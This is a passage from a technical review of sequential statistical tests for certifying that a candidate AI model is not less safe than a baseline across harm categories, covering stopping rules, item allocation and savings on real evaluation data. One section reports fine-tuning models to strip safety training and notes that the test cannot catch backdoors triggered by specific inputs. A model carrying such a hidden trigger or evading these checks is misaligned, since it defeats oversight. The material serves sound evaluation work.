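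Even after centring, large ratios q_j/w_j limit λ in the betting test. With the Neyman shares, the ratio for weapons is 1.86, which limits λ to 0.54. At the best permitted value of λ, about 0.48, a single weapons item that only the candidate fails reduces the evidence by almost 90%. The betting test then needs about 219 pairs, compared with 207 when sampling by weight, so the supposedly optimal shares make the test longer.

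Limiting the ratio solves this. If the evaluator raises the weapons share to 15% and reduces the others in proportion, the largest ratio is 1.33 and the test needs about 200 pairs. Hait derives such designs, in which no category's share may fall below a set fraction of its weight. The penalty applies to tests that rely on a known bound on the weighted differences, and Hait notes that some newer betting methods do not need such a bound.

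Hait's simulations show that the second-moment rule can need either fewer or more pairs than sampling by weight. In a simulated suite of four categories, with more than half of the weight on the most stable one, the median test took 765 pairs with the second-moment rule, 21% fewer than the 965 it took when sampling by weight. The largest ratio was 1.54. In the replay of recorded benchmark answers, which covered 57 subjects, the second-moment rule had ratios of up to 1.9 and took a median of 405 pairs, compared with 305 when sampling by weight.

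### Where Track-and-Stop's savings come from

In simulations by Russac and colleagues, adaptive sampling saved observations mainly through the choice of which version to test, rather than which category. Track-and-Stop needed 31% fewer observations than uniform sampling when it could choose both the version and the category. When it could choose only the version, and the category became known afterwards, it needed 28% fewer, which is more than nine tenths of the full saving.

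Once one of the two new versions was clearly better or worse than the control, the strategy could concentrate on the other. An evaluator comparing one candidate with one baseline has no third model to drop, and with paired items, both models answer equally often. The 31% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for a developer choosing among several candidates, but not for one testing a single candidate.

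Russac and colleagues' experiment with real website data has the same limitation. They compared two new versions of part of a web page with the existing one, using the proportion of visitors who clicked through to the next page. The four categories were six-hour periods of the day. Click rates ranged from about 3% to 6%, and the versions differed by at most a tenth of a percentage point within any period. All the variants of Track-and-Stop reached the target risk of 0.1 within the 14 million available observations. Uniform sampling used all the data and still had a calculated risk of 0.67, although its recommendation was correct. When the strategy could not choose the period, the best design gave one new version 11% of the visitors and the other two versions 44% each, so much of the advantage in this experiment also came from the split among versions.

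The variant that chose the period finished sooner than the others. Russac and colleagues call choosing the period unrealistic for a website, which cannot control when people visit. A safety evaluator with a labelled library of prompts can choose categories freely, so this finding may be more useful for AI evaluation than for the original web test.

### When uniform sampling wins

Adaptive rules can also do worse than uniform sampling. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimated a new model's accuracy on 500 questions, using earlier models' records to predict which questions it would answer correctly. For five simulated kinds of new model, they compared uniform sampling with a rule designed to make evidence grow as fast as possible and with two mixtures of rules. No rule was best in every case. Uniform sampling combined with a betting test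 was competitive in all five and sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

Part of their explanation is prediction mismatch. If the new model has different strengths from its predecessors, the evaluator picks the wrong questions, and the loss accumulates over the test. This mismatch hurt likelihood-ratio methods more than betting methods, which stay centred on the right average even when the predictions are poor.

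Hsu and Shekhar also point to uneven querying, which makes some questions very unlikely to come up. This restricts λ, as the rare weapons items do in the example. When testing whether the accuracy is 50%, their formula allows λ to be as high as 0.67 under uniform sampling, but only about 0.05 if the least likely question has a twentieth of its uniform chance. The adaptive rule did much worse than uniform sampling in the betting test even when they gave it the true probabilities, so better predictions would not have been enough.

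Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found a similar result in a related problem, where an evaluator chooses which items to send for expensive human labelling and uses a model's predictions for the rest. On three real datasets and one simulated dataset, labelling at a constant rate gave intervals about as narrow as those from a rule that partly favoured uncertain items, and often slightly narrower. Their analysis suggests that unreliable estimates of uncertainty may not fully explain this.

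These results are mainly a reason for caution about targeting individual items. Hsu and Shekhar ran only 16 simulations for each setting of the practical comparison, and describe their theoretical bounds as diagnostic rather than precise. An evaluator with a few categories has far fewer quantities to estimate than one with 500 questions, and can easily keep any category's share from becoming tiny.

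### When adaptive allocation is worth the trouble

The Neyman rule usually isn't worth using for a single candidate with a gap as large as the example's. It would save at most about 17 pairs, and the evaluator would have to estimate the variances within a test of roughly 200. Sampling categories in proportion to their weights needs no estimates and no correction. The choice of stopping rule matters far more, since the normal mixture needs about 20 times as many items as the betting test.

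In a longer test, the evaluator has more data for estimating the variances and can save more pairs. If the gap were 0.01 and the variances stayed the same, sampling by weight would need at least 4,500 pairs and the Neyman rule about 4,140. Saving roughly 360 pairs could justify some extra programming, particularly for agent tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each. Shen and colleagues also found that the benefit grew with the budget when they divided repeated attempts among benchmark tasks. Compared with equal division, their adaptive method reduced the variance by 13% with an average of eight attempts per task and by 34% with 64. Knowing the true variances would have reduced it by about 60%, so having to estimate them still limited the benefit at the larger budget. Variances also differ more among individual tasks than among whole categories, because a model always passes some tasks and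 always fails others, so the savings across categories will generally be smaller.

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by setting unequal shares before the test, based on an earlier pair of models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) supports using another model's behaviour in this way. It groups items by how much a surrogate model's answers vary in meaning. Dividing the budget among the groups equally or by size reduced the squared error to about 91% of that under uniform sampling. Using the surrogate to approximate the Neyman shares reduced it to 84%, close to the result with the true variances. Fixed shares also let the evaluator check the largest ratio q_j/w_j in advance. Setting shares this way is probably the best compromise for successive versions of one model, with adaptive sampling reserved for tests that are long, involve several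 candidates or have very unequal costs.

Whatever the method, a safety evaluator should set a minimum number of items for each category. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety, and they recommend quotas and published counts. In the example, the Neyman rule gives weapons only 21 of 196 pairs. If the candidate had the weapons regression, failing where the baseline passes on 4% of those items, there would be a 42% chance of seeing no such failure. Raising the weapons share to a quarter would increase the minimum total for the overall verdict by 21 pairs, to 217. Of these, 54 would be on weapons, giving the evaluator two and a half times as much evidence about the category where a regression could do the most harm.

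## Giving a verdict on every category

An evaluator may want to certify that the candidate is not worse than the baseline by more than the margin m in any category, or to report simultaneously valid intervals for all the category gaps. Certification gives a single yes-or-no answer, so the evaluator can test each category at the full error level α. In the example with four categories, certification takes about six times as many pairs as making the same claim about the overall gap. For simultaneous intervals, the evaluator must divide α among the categories, and with many categories these intervals can take a hundred times as many pairs as one overall interval.

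### Certification at the full error level

To certify a candidate, the evaluator keeps a separate e-process for each category. Each item multiplies the evidence in its own category by 1 + λ(D + m) and leaves the other categories unchanged. The candidate passes a category when the evidence in that category reaches 1/α, and the evaluator approves the candidate once it has passed every category. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20 in each category, whether there are four categories or 57.

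Approval requires every test to succeed, so running more tests does not raise the chance of a false approval, even though multiple testing usually makes mistakes more likely. Suppose the candidate is worse by more than m on weapons. A false approval is possible only if the weapons evidence reaches 20, which has a probability of at most 5% regardless of the results in other categories. The tests on self-harm, cyber misuse and harassment can only block the approval. If the candidate were worse by more than m in two categories with independent results, the chance of a false approval would be at most 0.25%.

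Hait attributes this argument to the statistician Berger, who published it in 1982. It is called intersection-union testing because the claim is an intersection (every category is within the margin) and the null hypothesis is a union (at least one is not).

Requiring a pass in every category lowers the chance of approving a good candidate on a limited budget. If the candidate has a 90% chance of passing each category within the budget, its chance of passing all of them is about 66% with four categories and 28% with 12.

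The evaluator can also learn how bad the worst category could be. Turner and Grünwald (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, show that the smallest of the categories' evidence values is valid evidence against the claim that at least one category gap is at or below a given value. Testing every possible value gives a lower bound on the worst category gap, again without dividing α. The evaluator could then report, for example, that no category is worse by more than 0.016, even if the protocol set the margin at 0.02.

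### The category nearest the margin needs the most items

Suppose the evaluator runs N pairs and takes a share w_j of them from category j. If the results are roughly normal, these pairs add

N w_j (d_j + m)² / (2σ_j²)

on average to the logarithm of the evidence that category j is within the margin. One category beyond the margin is enough to make the claim false, so the verdict is only as secure as the category with the least evidence. Moving items toward that category helps until all the categories have equal evidence, which gives

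w_j proportional to σ_j² / (d_j + m)²,

and a characteristic time of

T* = 2 Σ σ_j² / (d_j + m)².

Hait's information bound gives the same result when the set of weightings contains, for each category, one that puts all the weight on that category. The weights q_j no longer appear, because a regression in a category now counts however small that category's weight is. With m = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the example needs the following numbers of pairs.

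| Category | d_j + m | σ_j² | Share of items | Minimum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.058 | 16% | 97 |
| Cyber misuse | 0.10 | 0.114 | 11% | 68 |
| Weapons | 0.02 | 0.020 | 51% | 300 |
| Harassment | 0.08 | 0.136 | 22% | 128 |

The total is about 590 pairs, compared with about 95 for showing that the candidate is not worse overall by more than 0.02. Half of them go to weapons, even though its differences vary the least, because the models tie there and the candidate is only the margin away from failing. The normal approximation is also least accurate for weapons, where the models differ on one item in 50. The exact calculation gives about 390 pairs for weapons and 695 in total.

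If the candidate failed on 6% of weapons items instead of 5%, and both models still failed on 4%, the candidate would be within the margin, but that category alone would need almost 2,000 pairs.

The evaluator can sample each category until it passes and then stop, without knowing the best shares, because the guarantee holds no matter when the evidence reaches 20. Categories close to the margin then automatically receive more items. It makes sense to start with the categories most likely to fail, because if the candidate never passes the weapons category, any pairs already used on harassment were wasted.

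Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, studied the corresponding problem of comparing several averages with a threshold. They proved that the numbers of samples needed to show that each average is above the threshold add up in the same way. Always sampling the category with the lowest lower confidence bound reaches the minimum total as α becomes small.

### What an interval for every category costs

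Certification at the full level does not keep the chance of any error among separate statements about the categories within that level. Suppose the candidate passes self-harm, cyber misuse and harassment but not weapons, and the evaluator publishes the three passes. If all three true gaps were at the margin, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be as high as 14%.

To make all the intervals correct at once, the evaluator can build each confidence sequence with an error level of α/J, where J is the number of categories. The chance that any of them ever misses its true gap is then at most J × α/J = α. For a one-sided bound, four categories raise the evidence threshold from 20 to 80, and 57 categories raise it to 1,140. The number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so each category needs about 46% more pairs with four categories and about 2.35 times as many with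 57.

Readers can combine these intervals using any weights, including weights they choose after seeing the results. If L_j and U_j are the ends of the interval for category j, the overall gap lies between

Σ q_j L_j and Σ q_j U_j.

The developer and the regulator could each apply their own weights to the same published intervals.

Combining the intervals this way takes more pairs than necessary, however. In an ordinary average, an overestimate in one category partly cancels an underestimate in another, but adding the ends of the intervals allows for every category being at its worst at once. Suppose J categories have equal weights and variances, and each gets N/J of the pairs. Each interval is then √J times as wide as one based on all N pairs, and averaging the intervals does not make them narrower. Reaching the same precision therefore takes J times as many pairs, and dividing α among the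 categories raises that number further.

In the example, an overall verdict of "safer" based on four one-sided category bounds would need at least 1,040 pairs, compared with 196 for a direct test. The difference is similar in Hait's simulated suite of four categories, where the best design with simultaneous intervals stopped at a median of 4,520 pairs, while the direct test that sampled by weight took 965.

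An evaluator can use both methods on the same results, testing each category at level α to decide on release and publishing intervals computed at α/J. The chance of a false approval or an incorrect interval is then at most 2α.

### The two-thirds rule

Simultaneous intervals also change the best way to divide the items. Neyman's rule minimizes a variance, but here the evaluator wants to minimize the width of the combined interval, which is roughly proportional to

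q_1σ_1/√n_1 + … + q_Jσ_J/√n_J.

One more pair in category j reduces this sum by about q_jσ_j/(2n_j^(3/2)). Setting these reductions equal across categories gives

n_j proportional to (q_jσ_j)^(2/3).

A category with eight times the q_jσ_j of another therefore gets four times as many items, whereas Neyman's rule would give it eight times as many. In the example, the shares become 33% for self-harm, 34% for cyber misuse, 15% for weapons and 18% for harassment. If the intervals are based only on the known range of the results, not their variance, the shares are proportional to q_j^(2/3). If the cost per pair, c_j, differs between categories, Hait's formula is (q_jσ_j/c_j)^(2/3).

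In the example, the rule saves only about 2% of the pairs relative to Neyman's shares and 6% relative to sampling by weight. It holds only for intervals whose widths shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of items, which may not be true in small samples. An evaluator should first decide whether simultaneous intervals are necessary, since using them multiplies the number of pairs by about five.

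### A replay with 57 subjects

Hait also used the replay of recorded benchmark answers to measure the penalty for using simultaneous intervals. The record, PromptEval, contains 15 language models' answers to the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test under 100 differently worded prompts. Hait compared Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, whose accuracies averaged 79.7% and 69.9% with all subjects weighted equally. In each simulated evaluation, a program drew question-prompt pairs at random, compared the two models' results and stopped when the interval for the overall gap excluded zero.

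The median evaluation took 305 pairs with one pooled interval. With 57 simultaneous intervals, the best of six designs took 30,385, about 100 times as many. This is close to the factor of about 120 expected from the argument above, since 57 equal categories should multiply the number of pairs by 57 and dividing α should roughly double it.

The method of dividing the items mattered much less. With equal subject weights, all five fixed designs took between 32,000 and 33,000 pairs. When Hait weighted subjects by their number of questions, Neyman's shares took 32,585 pairs and the two-thirds rule took 24,585, so the rule can reduce the number of pairs by about a quarter.

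Hait also tested claims between these extremes, weighting the subjects in three ways: equally, by number of questions, and with extra weight on science and mathematics.

| Claim | Median pairs |
|---|---|
| Better under one chosen weighting | 185 to 205 |
| Better under all three weightings | 285 |
| An interval for each of the three weightings | 445 |
| An interval for each of the 57 subjects | 23,985 to 30,385 |

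The second row uses the intersection-union argument, so adding two more weightings required only 80 to 100 extra pairs. This figure is favourable because the three weightings are similar and Hait calculated the shares for the second and third rows from the complete data. The evaluator also checked the results every ten pairs in the first three rows, but every hundred in the last.

The factor of 100 is not a general estimate of what pooling saves. The comparison method is conservative, and Hait acknowledges that an overall verdict alone would not require 57 simultaneous intervals. The data concern correct answers to exam questions rather than safety failures, and the gap of almost ten points is larger than many differences between successive models. Hait also chose the two models after seeing the full ranking.

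Certifying every subject separately could take even more pairs. Llama was more accurate in all 57 subjects, but it led by only 0.29 percentage points in the closest one. Even if that subject had the lowest variance in the data, showing that Llama was better there would take about 40,000 pairs. With a margin of 0.02, certifying that subject could take as few as 650. Certifying many categories is therefore realistic only if the margin is not too small.

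### Combining evidence without adding intervals

An evaluator can sample every category separately and still reach an overall verdict without adding intervals. *Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) develops a test that does this for election audits, where officials sample ballots from separate groups, or strata, to check the reported winner.

In a safety comparison, many combinations of category gaps satisfy the null hypothesis Δ = 0, such as +0.03 on self-harm, −0.04 on cyber misuse and zero elsewhere. For each combination, the evaluator calculates the evidence in each category that the true gap is larger than the combination allows, then multiplies these values. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the smallest product reaches 1/α. The evaluator does not need to divide α, because if the null hypothesis is true, one of the combinations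 covers the true gaps, and its product reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Multiplying also lets moderate evidence from several categories combine into strong evidence.

Spertus and colleagues compared their test with the sum of separate bounds in simulated audits of two strata. They gave the separate bounds an unfair advantage by leaving out the correction for multiple intervals. Their test still generally needed fewer ballots, except with some simple betting rules.

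The smallest product is hard to find. In one set of simulations, using the same bets for every combination took an average of 400 ballots, the maximum allowed. Adapting the bets in 100 separate ranges of combinations reduced the average to 57, but increased the computing time from 0.3 to about 20 seconds. With more than two strata, methods that are close to optimal become hard to compute, although Spertus and colleagues found a betting rule that works for any number of strata.

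A badly chosen rule may never detect a real improvement. This can happen if the evaluator alternates between two equally weighted categories and always bets the same fraction. One combination assumes a very large gap in category 1 and a very small one in category 2, so the evidence against it shrinks with each item from category 1 and grows with each item from category 2. The reverse is true for the combination with the gaps swapped. With equal sampling, the evidence may never reach the threshold against both. Spertus and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every observation favours the true conclusion.

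Turner and Grünwald use a similar construction for the average effect in medical trials, where patients in each stratum receive either a treatment or a control. Their method suits a safety test in which each model gets different items. It also produces an interval for each stratum, and these intervals must each be computed at level α/J if all of them are to be correct at once.

"Cross-talk" can improve the intervals by letting the evaluator use results from one stratum to choose bets in another. The intervals become narrower if the strata are similar and may become wider if they are not, but they remain valid either way. In a simulation where the strata had equal control rates, sharing information about that rate made the interval for a stratum with little data shrink much faster. The benefit would be uneven in the running example. The candidate's odds of failing are 0.57 times the baseline's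 on self-harm and 0.55 times on cyber misuse, so results from each could help with the other, but on weapons the two models' odds are equal.

An evaluator who wants only an overall verdict and can sample items by weight has little reason to use either method, since the pooled betting test is simpler. Both methods are more useful when each category has its own fixed supply of items.

### Raising an alarm if any category has worsened

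A developer monitoring a released model may want an alarm as soon as there is good evidence that any category has worsened. The null hypothesis is now that no category is worse, and good evidence that one category is worse is enough to reject it. Each additional category therefore adds another chance of a false alarm. If the models are equally safe and each of 16 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 56%. The usual solution for J categories, the Bonferroni correction, raises the threshold in each category from 1/α to J/α.

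Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare the Bonferroni correction with other ways of merging the evidence. The evaluator can average the categories' evidence values and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. This alarm never comes later than Bonferroni's, because the average is at least the largest value divided by J. If the categories' results are independent, the evaluator can instead multiply the values. Their "balanced" test uses half the average plus half the product.

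The table shows two possible sets of evidence from four categories, with α = 0.05.

| Evidence by category | Largest (needs 80) | Average (needs 20) | Product (needs 20) | Balanced (needs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 5, 1 | 50 | 21.5 | 7,500 | 3,761 |
| 90, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 90 | 22.8 | 5.4 | 14.1 |

Multiplication works best when several categories have worsened, but if only one has, the others lower the product. In simulations with 250 data streams, the product test usually stopped within 50 steps when 75% of the streams had changed, but did not stop within 1,000 when only 1% had. The balanced test was close to the fastest in both cases. Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern with a medical image classifier that was biased on eight of ten image types. The product and balanced tests detected the bias first. After the researchers corrected the classifier on every type except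 colon endoscopy, the average and Bonferroni tests were fastest.

Bharti and colleagues assume that new data arrive from every category at each step. An evaluator who instead chooses which category to test next can concentrate on the one that looks worst. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) combines all the results into a single e-process. The threshold for an alarm stays at 1/α however the evaluator uses past results to choose the next category. As α becomes small, the method needs about as many observations as if the evaluator had known from the start which category would give the strongest evidence. An alarm shows that at least one category has worsened, but identifying which requires a separate corrected test.

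An alarm can need fewer pairs than a certificate because it does not require strong evidence in every category. In the variant with the weapons regression, the gap is −0.03. Detecting this deterioration takes about 310 weapons pairs if the evaluator tests only that category, or about 455 with Bonferroni's threshold for four categories. Showing that the deterioration exceeds the margin of 0.02 takes about 2,800 pairs, because the gap is only 0.01 beyond the margin.

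Kaufmann and colleagues designed Murphy sampling, named after Murphy's law, to adapt to whether all the categories' averages are above the threshold or at least one is below it. The rule keeps a probability distribution for each category's average. Before each item, it draws one possible average per category, redrawing the whole set until at least one is below the threshold, and then samples the category with the lowest draw. They proved that, in both cases, each category's share of the samples approaches the best share.

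The absence of an alarm does not show that any drop in safety is within tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which a model's score has fallen by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless there is significant evidence that the loss exceeds the tolerance would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance would release it less than 0.1% of the time. Correcting the alarm for multiple categories makes the first rule even more likely to release the model, because stopping the release then requires stronger evidence of harm.

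## What has been saved on real evaluation data

On real evaluation data, stopping rules would have saved up to 97% of the planned work. The largest savings come from measuring one model's score less precisely, or from starting with far more trials than necessary. The published experiment closest to a release decision tested whether a new model was clearly better than the current one, and the saving was 37%. Nobody appears to have published a sequential test that compares two models on safety items by category of harm, so most of the evidence comes from tests of general ability.

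### Accepting a less precise score

Arviv and colleagues at IBM replayed the recorded answers of 206 models that handle both images and text. The answers came from a public leaderboard that covers 31 benchmarks, but the experiments used six datasets with about 14,400 items in total. Each dataset counted equally toward a model's score. They evaluated the models in batches, with intervals based on Pocock's method for planned looks at the data. The table shows how many items it took to measure one model's score to a given precision.

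| Precision of the score | Share of items needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | about 15% |
| ±2.5 points | 20% |
| ±2 points | about 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about 50% |
| ±1.35 points | 100% |

The second row shows the paper's headline saving of 80%. Another rule, which stopped once further items hardly narrowed the interval, saved 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision. So about 44 of the 80 percentage points came from skipping items that added almost no precision, and the other 36 came from accepting an interval about 1.7 times as wide.

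So many items contributed so little because most of the benchmark's items are in datasets that add little to the uncertainty of the overall score. One dataset, MMBench, has about half of the items but only a sixth of the weight. If results vary equally in all six datasets, MMBench accounts for about 3% of the variance of the overall score. Discarding half of MMBench's items, a quarter of the total, would then widen the interval by less than 2%. The smallest datasets limit the precision, and Arviv and colleagues recommend enlarging those that are small and variable. Similarly, if a safety suite gave weapons a large weight but few items, writing more weapons items would help more than any stopping rule.

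Neither saving depends on one model being better than another. The number of items needed for ±2.5 points depends mainly on how much the results vary, so a fixed sample of about 2,900 items would have given similar precision. An interval of ±2.5 points is also too wide for many comparisons. In the four-category example, the weighted failure rates are 14% and 9.4%, so separate intervals of ±2.5 points around them would overlap.

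### Stopping when one model is clearly better

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the best 50, stopping as soon as the difference was significant at the 5% level. Here the saving does come from stopping early. The test usually left at least 60% of the items unused when the models were more than 2 points apart, but it typically used the whole benchmark when they were less than 1.2 points apart. About 24% of all pairs never reached significance. This fits the theory, in which halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed.

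The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. The sequential test could use up to twelve times as many items, so this result shows an advantage in power rather than a saving in items. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size test uses each item more efficiently.

In a second version, the test could also stop with the conclusion that the models were within 2 points of each other. Tests of nearly tied pairs then finished much sooner, but a test that ends this way does not establish which model is better.

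The experiment closest to a release decision used 100 random pairs from the best 15 models, with one model in each pair treated as the current model. Each test stopped when it showed with 95% confidence that the other model was at least 2 points better, or when such an improvement had become unlikely. The tests used 63% of the items on average. This 37% saving includes both successful tests and tests stopped for futility, so a developer who needs a positive result may save less. The requirement was also stricter than non-inferiority, since the evaluator had to show that Δ was above +0.02 instead of above −0.02.

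Two features of the design affect how far these figures apply elsewhere. The test statistic uses a pooled variance rather than the variance of the paired differences, so a paired test might have finished sooner. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for multiple comparisons when they ranked five models at once using 60% of the items, so the error level applies to each pair of models but not to the whole ranking.

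### Starting with too large a budget

Pilditch tested optstop, the package that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, in nine settings. Each had about 200 items with ten repetitions each, or about 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded when optstop would have stopped, so the full and shortened results came from the same responses.

The pass-or-fail tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, with success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six settings tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a writing benchmark, limiting its answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to produce low, medium and high scores.

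| Type of score | Average saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 73% | 59% to 84% |
| Ordered categories from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% to 92% |
| Continuous | 95% | 93% to 97% |

The average saving was 81%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. A stricter item-by-item check confirmed that the results were equivalent in six of the nine settings and was inconclusive in the other three.

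Much of the saving came from the original plan being larger than any setting needed. The slowest setting stopped after about 860 trials, so a fixed budget of that size would have met the stopping rule in all nine settings and saved 57%. Adapting the number of trials to each setting raised the average saving to 81%. Pilditch found that fixed samples of the sizes at which optstop stopped were also accurate, within 1.7 points of the full result for pass-or-fail scores and 0.3 points for continuous ones. Unlike a fixed sample, optstop doesn't require knowing the right size beforehand. Pilditch notes that the saving is smaller for an evaluation with fewer items or repetitions.

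Continuous scores saved the most because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail, and Pilditch recommends graded scoring where the task allows it. A safety evaluator could score the severity of each failure, but that changes the question, because average severity can improve while the number of serious failures rises. The results for ordered categories are even less relevant to safety. For these, optstop estimates the most common score, which is "harmless" for both models when most responses are harmless. The savings in these settings also depended heavily on item order, rising to between 96% and 97% when Pilditch shuffled the items.

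Because optstop only checks precision, none of these figures shows how much a test with a limit on false approvals would save.

### Why rare failures need extra trials

A run of good results can make an estimate look precise before a rare failure appears. To guard against this, optstop widens intervals near zero fivefold. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

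If each "success" were a harmful response, 120 independent trials would have a 46% chance of containing none, compared with 0.3% for 910 trials. Stricter settings of the safeguard used between 1,590 and 1,920 of the 2,000 trials and made the estimate only slightly more accurate.

Before relying on this protection, an evaluator should check the safeguard's threshold and how responses are scored. The synthetic test applied the safeguard to success rates below 10%, but the package's default is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so the safeguard might not have prevented the premature stop. The safeguard also protects only low scores. If the evaluator records a safe response as 1, a failure rate of 1% appears as a score of 99%, and optstop stops as early as it would for any other high score. Pilditch designed the rule for measuring capabilities, where an occasional failure by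 a competent model matters less than an occasional success by a weak one. Occasional failures do matter in a safety test, so the evaluator should record harmful responses as 1.

### Grading fewer responses

Another way to save is to get more information from each graded response. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for estimating one model's average score on a fixed pool of items, with intervals that remain valid at every look. A smaller model, the surrogate, provides a predicted score for every item before the test. The evaluator then draws items at random, favouring those where the prediction is uncertain. After each draw, the estimate of the pool's average is

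(graded scores so far + predicted scores of the remaining items)/N + (actual score − predicted score)/(N × q),

where N is the number of items in the pool and q is the probability of drawing that item. As with the centred score for category gaps, poor predictions make the test longer but leave the estimate right on average.

The table gives the median number of graded items needed to reach a 95% interval 5 points wide. The "simpler version" draws items uniformly and uses no surrogate.

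| Task | Items in pool | Ordinary betting test | Simpler version | Full method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| Exam questions | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| News topics | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |
| Toxicity | 99,442 | 745.5 | 765 | 529 | 29% |

All three methods have the same target precision and error level, so these savings don't come from accepting a weaker result. On the first three tasks, more than half of the saving came from the simpler version's way of combining results. On toxicity, the only safety task, the simpler version saved nothing, so the entire gain came from the surrogate and the choice of items. This gain may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose the value of one setting after trying five on the same data.

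The method reduces grading but not necessarily total cost. In the toxicity test, it saved about 217 gradings of the larger model, but the surrogate had to answer all 99,442 prompts and an automatic grader had to score its answers. This saves money only if grading the larger model costs much more than obtaining the surrogate's scores, or if those scores already exist. They often exist when a developer tests successive versions of a model, because the baseline's graded responses can serve as predictions for the candidate. The estimates would still be too imprecise to compare two fairly safe models. Average toxicity was 4.7%, so an interval 5 percentage points wide might run from about 2% to 7%.

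*CELEUS* also warns about changing categories during a test. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, regroups items as results arrive, then calculates its intervals from the same results. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, 16.1% of its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value, compared with 2.1% for the new method. An evaluator who redraws harm categories after seeing which items a model fails takes the same risk.

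### When the evidence is too thin for a verdict

A sequential test saves nothing if the models rarely differ and the suite is small. *Deadline-Valid Replay* (Gao, ICML 2026) compared four ways of running Qwen2.5 models, such as answering once or generating several answers. An answer counted only if it was correct and arrived before a deadline. The apparent leader changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the evidence threshold of 20. The highest evidence value was 3.675, for two methods that differed on only 3 of 120 prompts.

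That comparison could not have reached the threshold, because three disagreements can raise the evidence in a betting test only to 8. Even if every disagreement favoured the same method, reaching the threshold would take five, or 200 prompts on average at the same rate. To limit the chance of any false positive across all 72 comparisons, Gao would have needed a threshold of 1,440, which takes at least 11 disagreements, or about 440 prompts.

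The sequential test in Gao's comparison used every prompt, but it did not count a lead based on three prompts as an established difference. A leaderboard would have shown the leading model as the winner.

### A sequential safety test without harm categories

The closest published test to a comparison of a baseline and a candidate on safety is an alarm for changes in behaviour. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, imagined a regulator who has approved a model and wants to check later that the deployed version still behaves the same way. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The evidence is then multiplied by

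(1 + φ(baseline's score) − φ(new version's score))/e^ε.

The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches which scores distinguish the two versions. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the regulator is willing to ignore. If the true difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The evidence therefore cannot grow on average, and the usual threshold of 20 applies.

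To test the alarm, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each as training progressed. For Llama 3, the alarm detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it detected larger changes sooner. When both sets of answers came from the same unchanged model, it gave false alarms less than 4% of the time.

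They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. Average toxicity rose, and one of the resulting models was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Richter and colleagues used the difference between runs of the original model with different sampling settings as a strict tolerance. Safety evaluators could set their margins similarly, by measuring how much a model's failure rate varies under changes they already consider harmless.

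This experiment measured how quickly the test detects a change, not how much it saves over a fixed-size test. The alarm responds to improvements as well as deteriorations, so a developer could not use it alone to approve a candidate. The test combines all the prompts into one toxicity score, and Richter and colleagues warn that it is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers). The test could miss a regression in one small category for the same reason.

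Other studies have some of the missing parts. *SafeStart* (2026) uses paired safety prompts and a margin of 3 percentage points to test whether a cheaper way of running a model makes it less safe, but it fixes the number of prompts in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* applies e-processes to many pairs of models, but it uses people's preferences between answers instead of safety failures.

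*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings on safety items. The study used the results of 192 models on eight benchmarks to estimate how informative each item is. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen during the test were enough to estimate a model's full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. This saving relies on new models failing in similar ways to earlier ones, and a candidate with an unusual weakness, such as a regression on weapons alone, might not. The method also does not limit the chance of a false approval.

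*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, shows the same gap. It covers 119 papers published up to August 2026, including 15 on sequential decisions and stopping, and labels none of those 15 as safety research. It labels six other papers as safety research, but four of them reduce the amount of grading and two select prompts.

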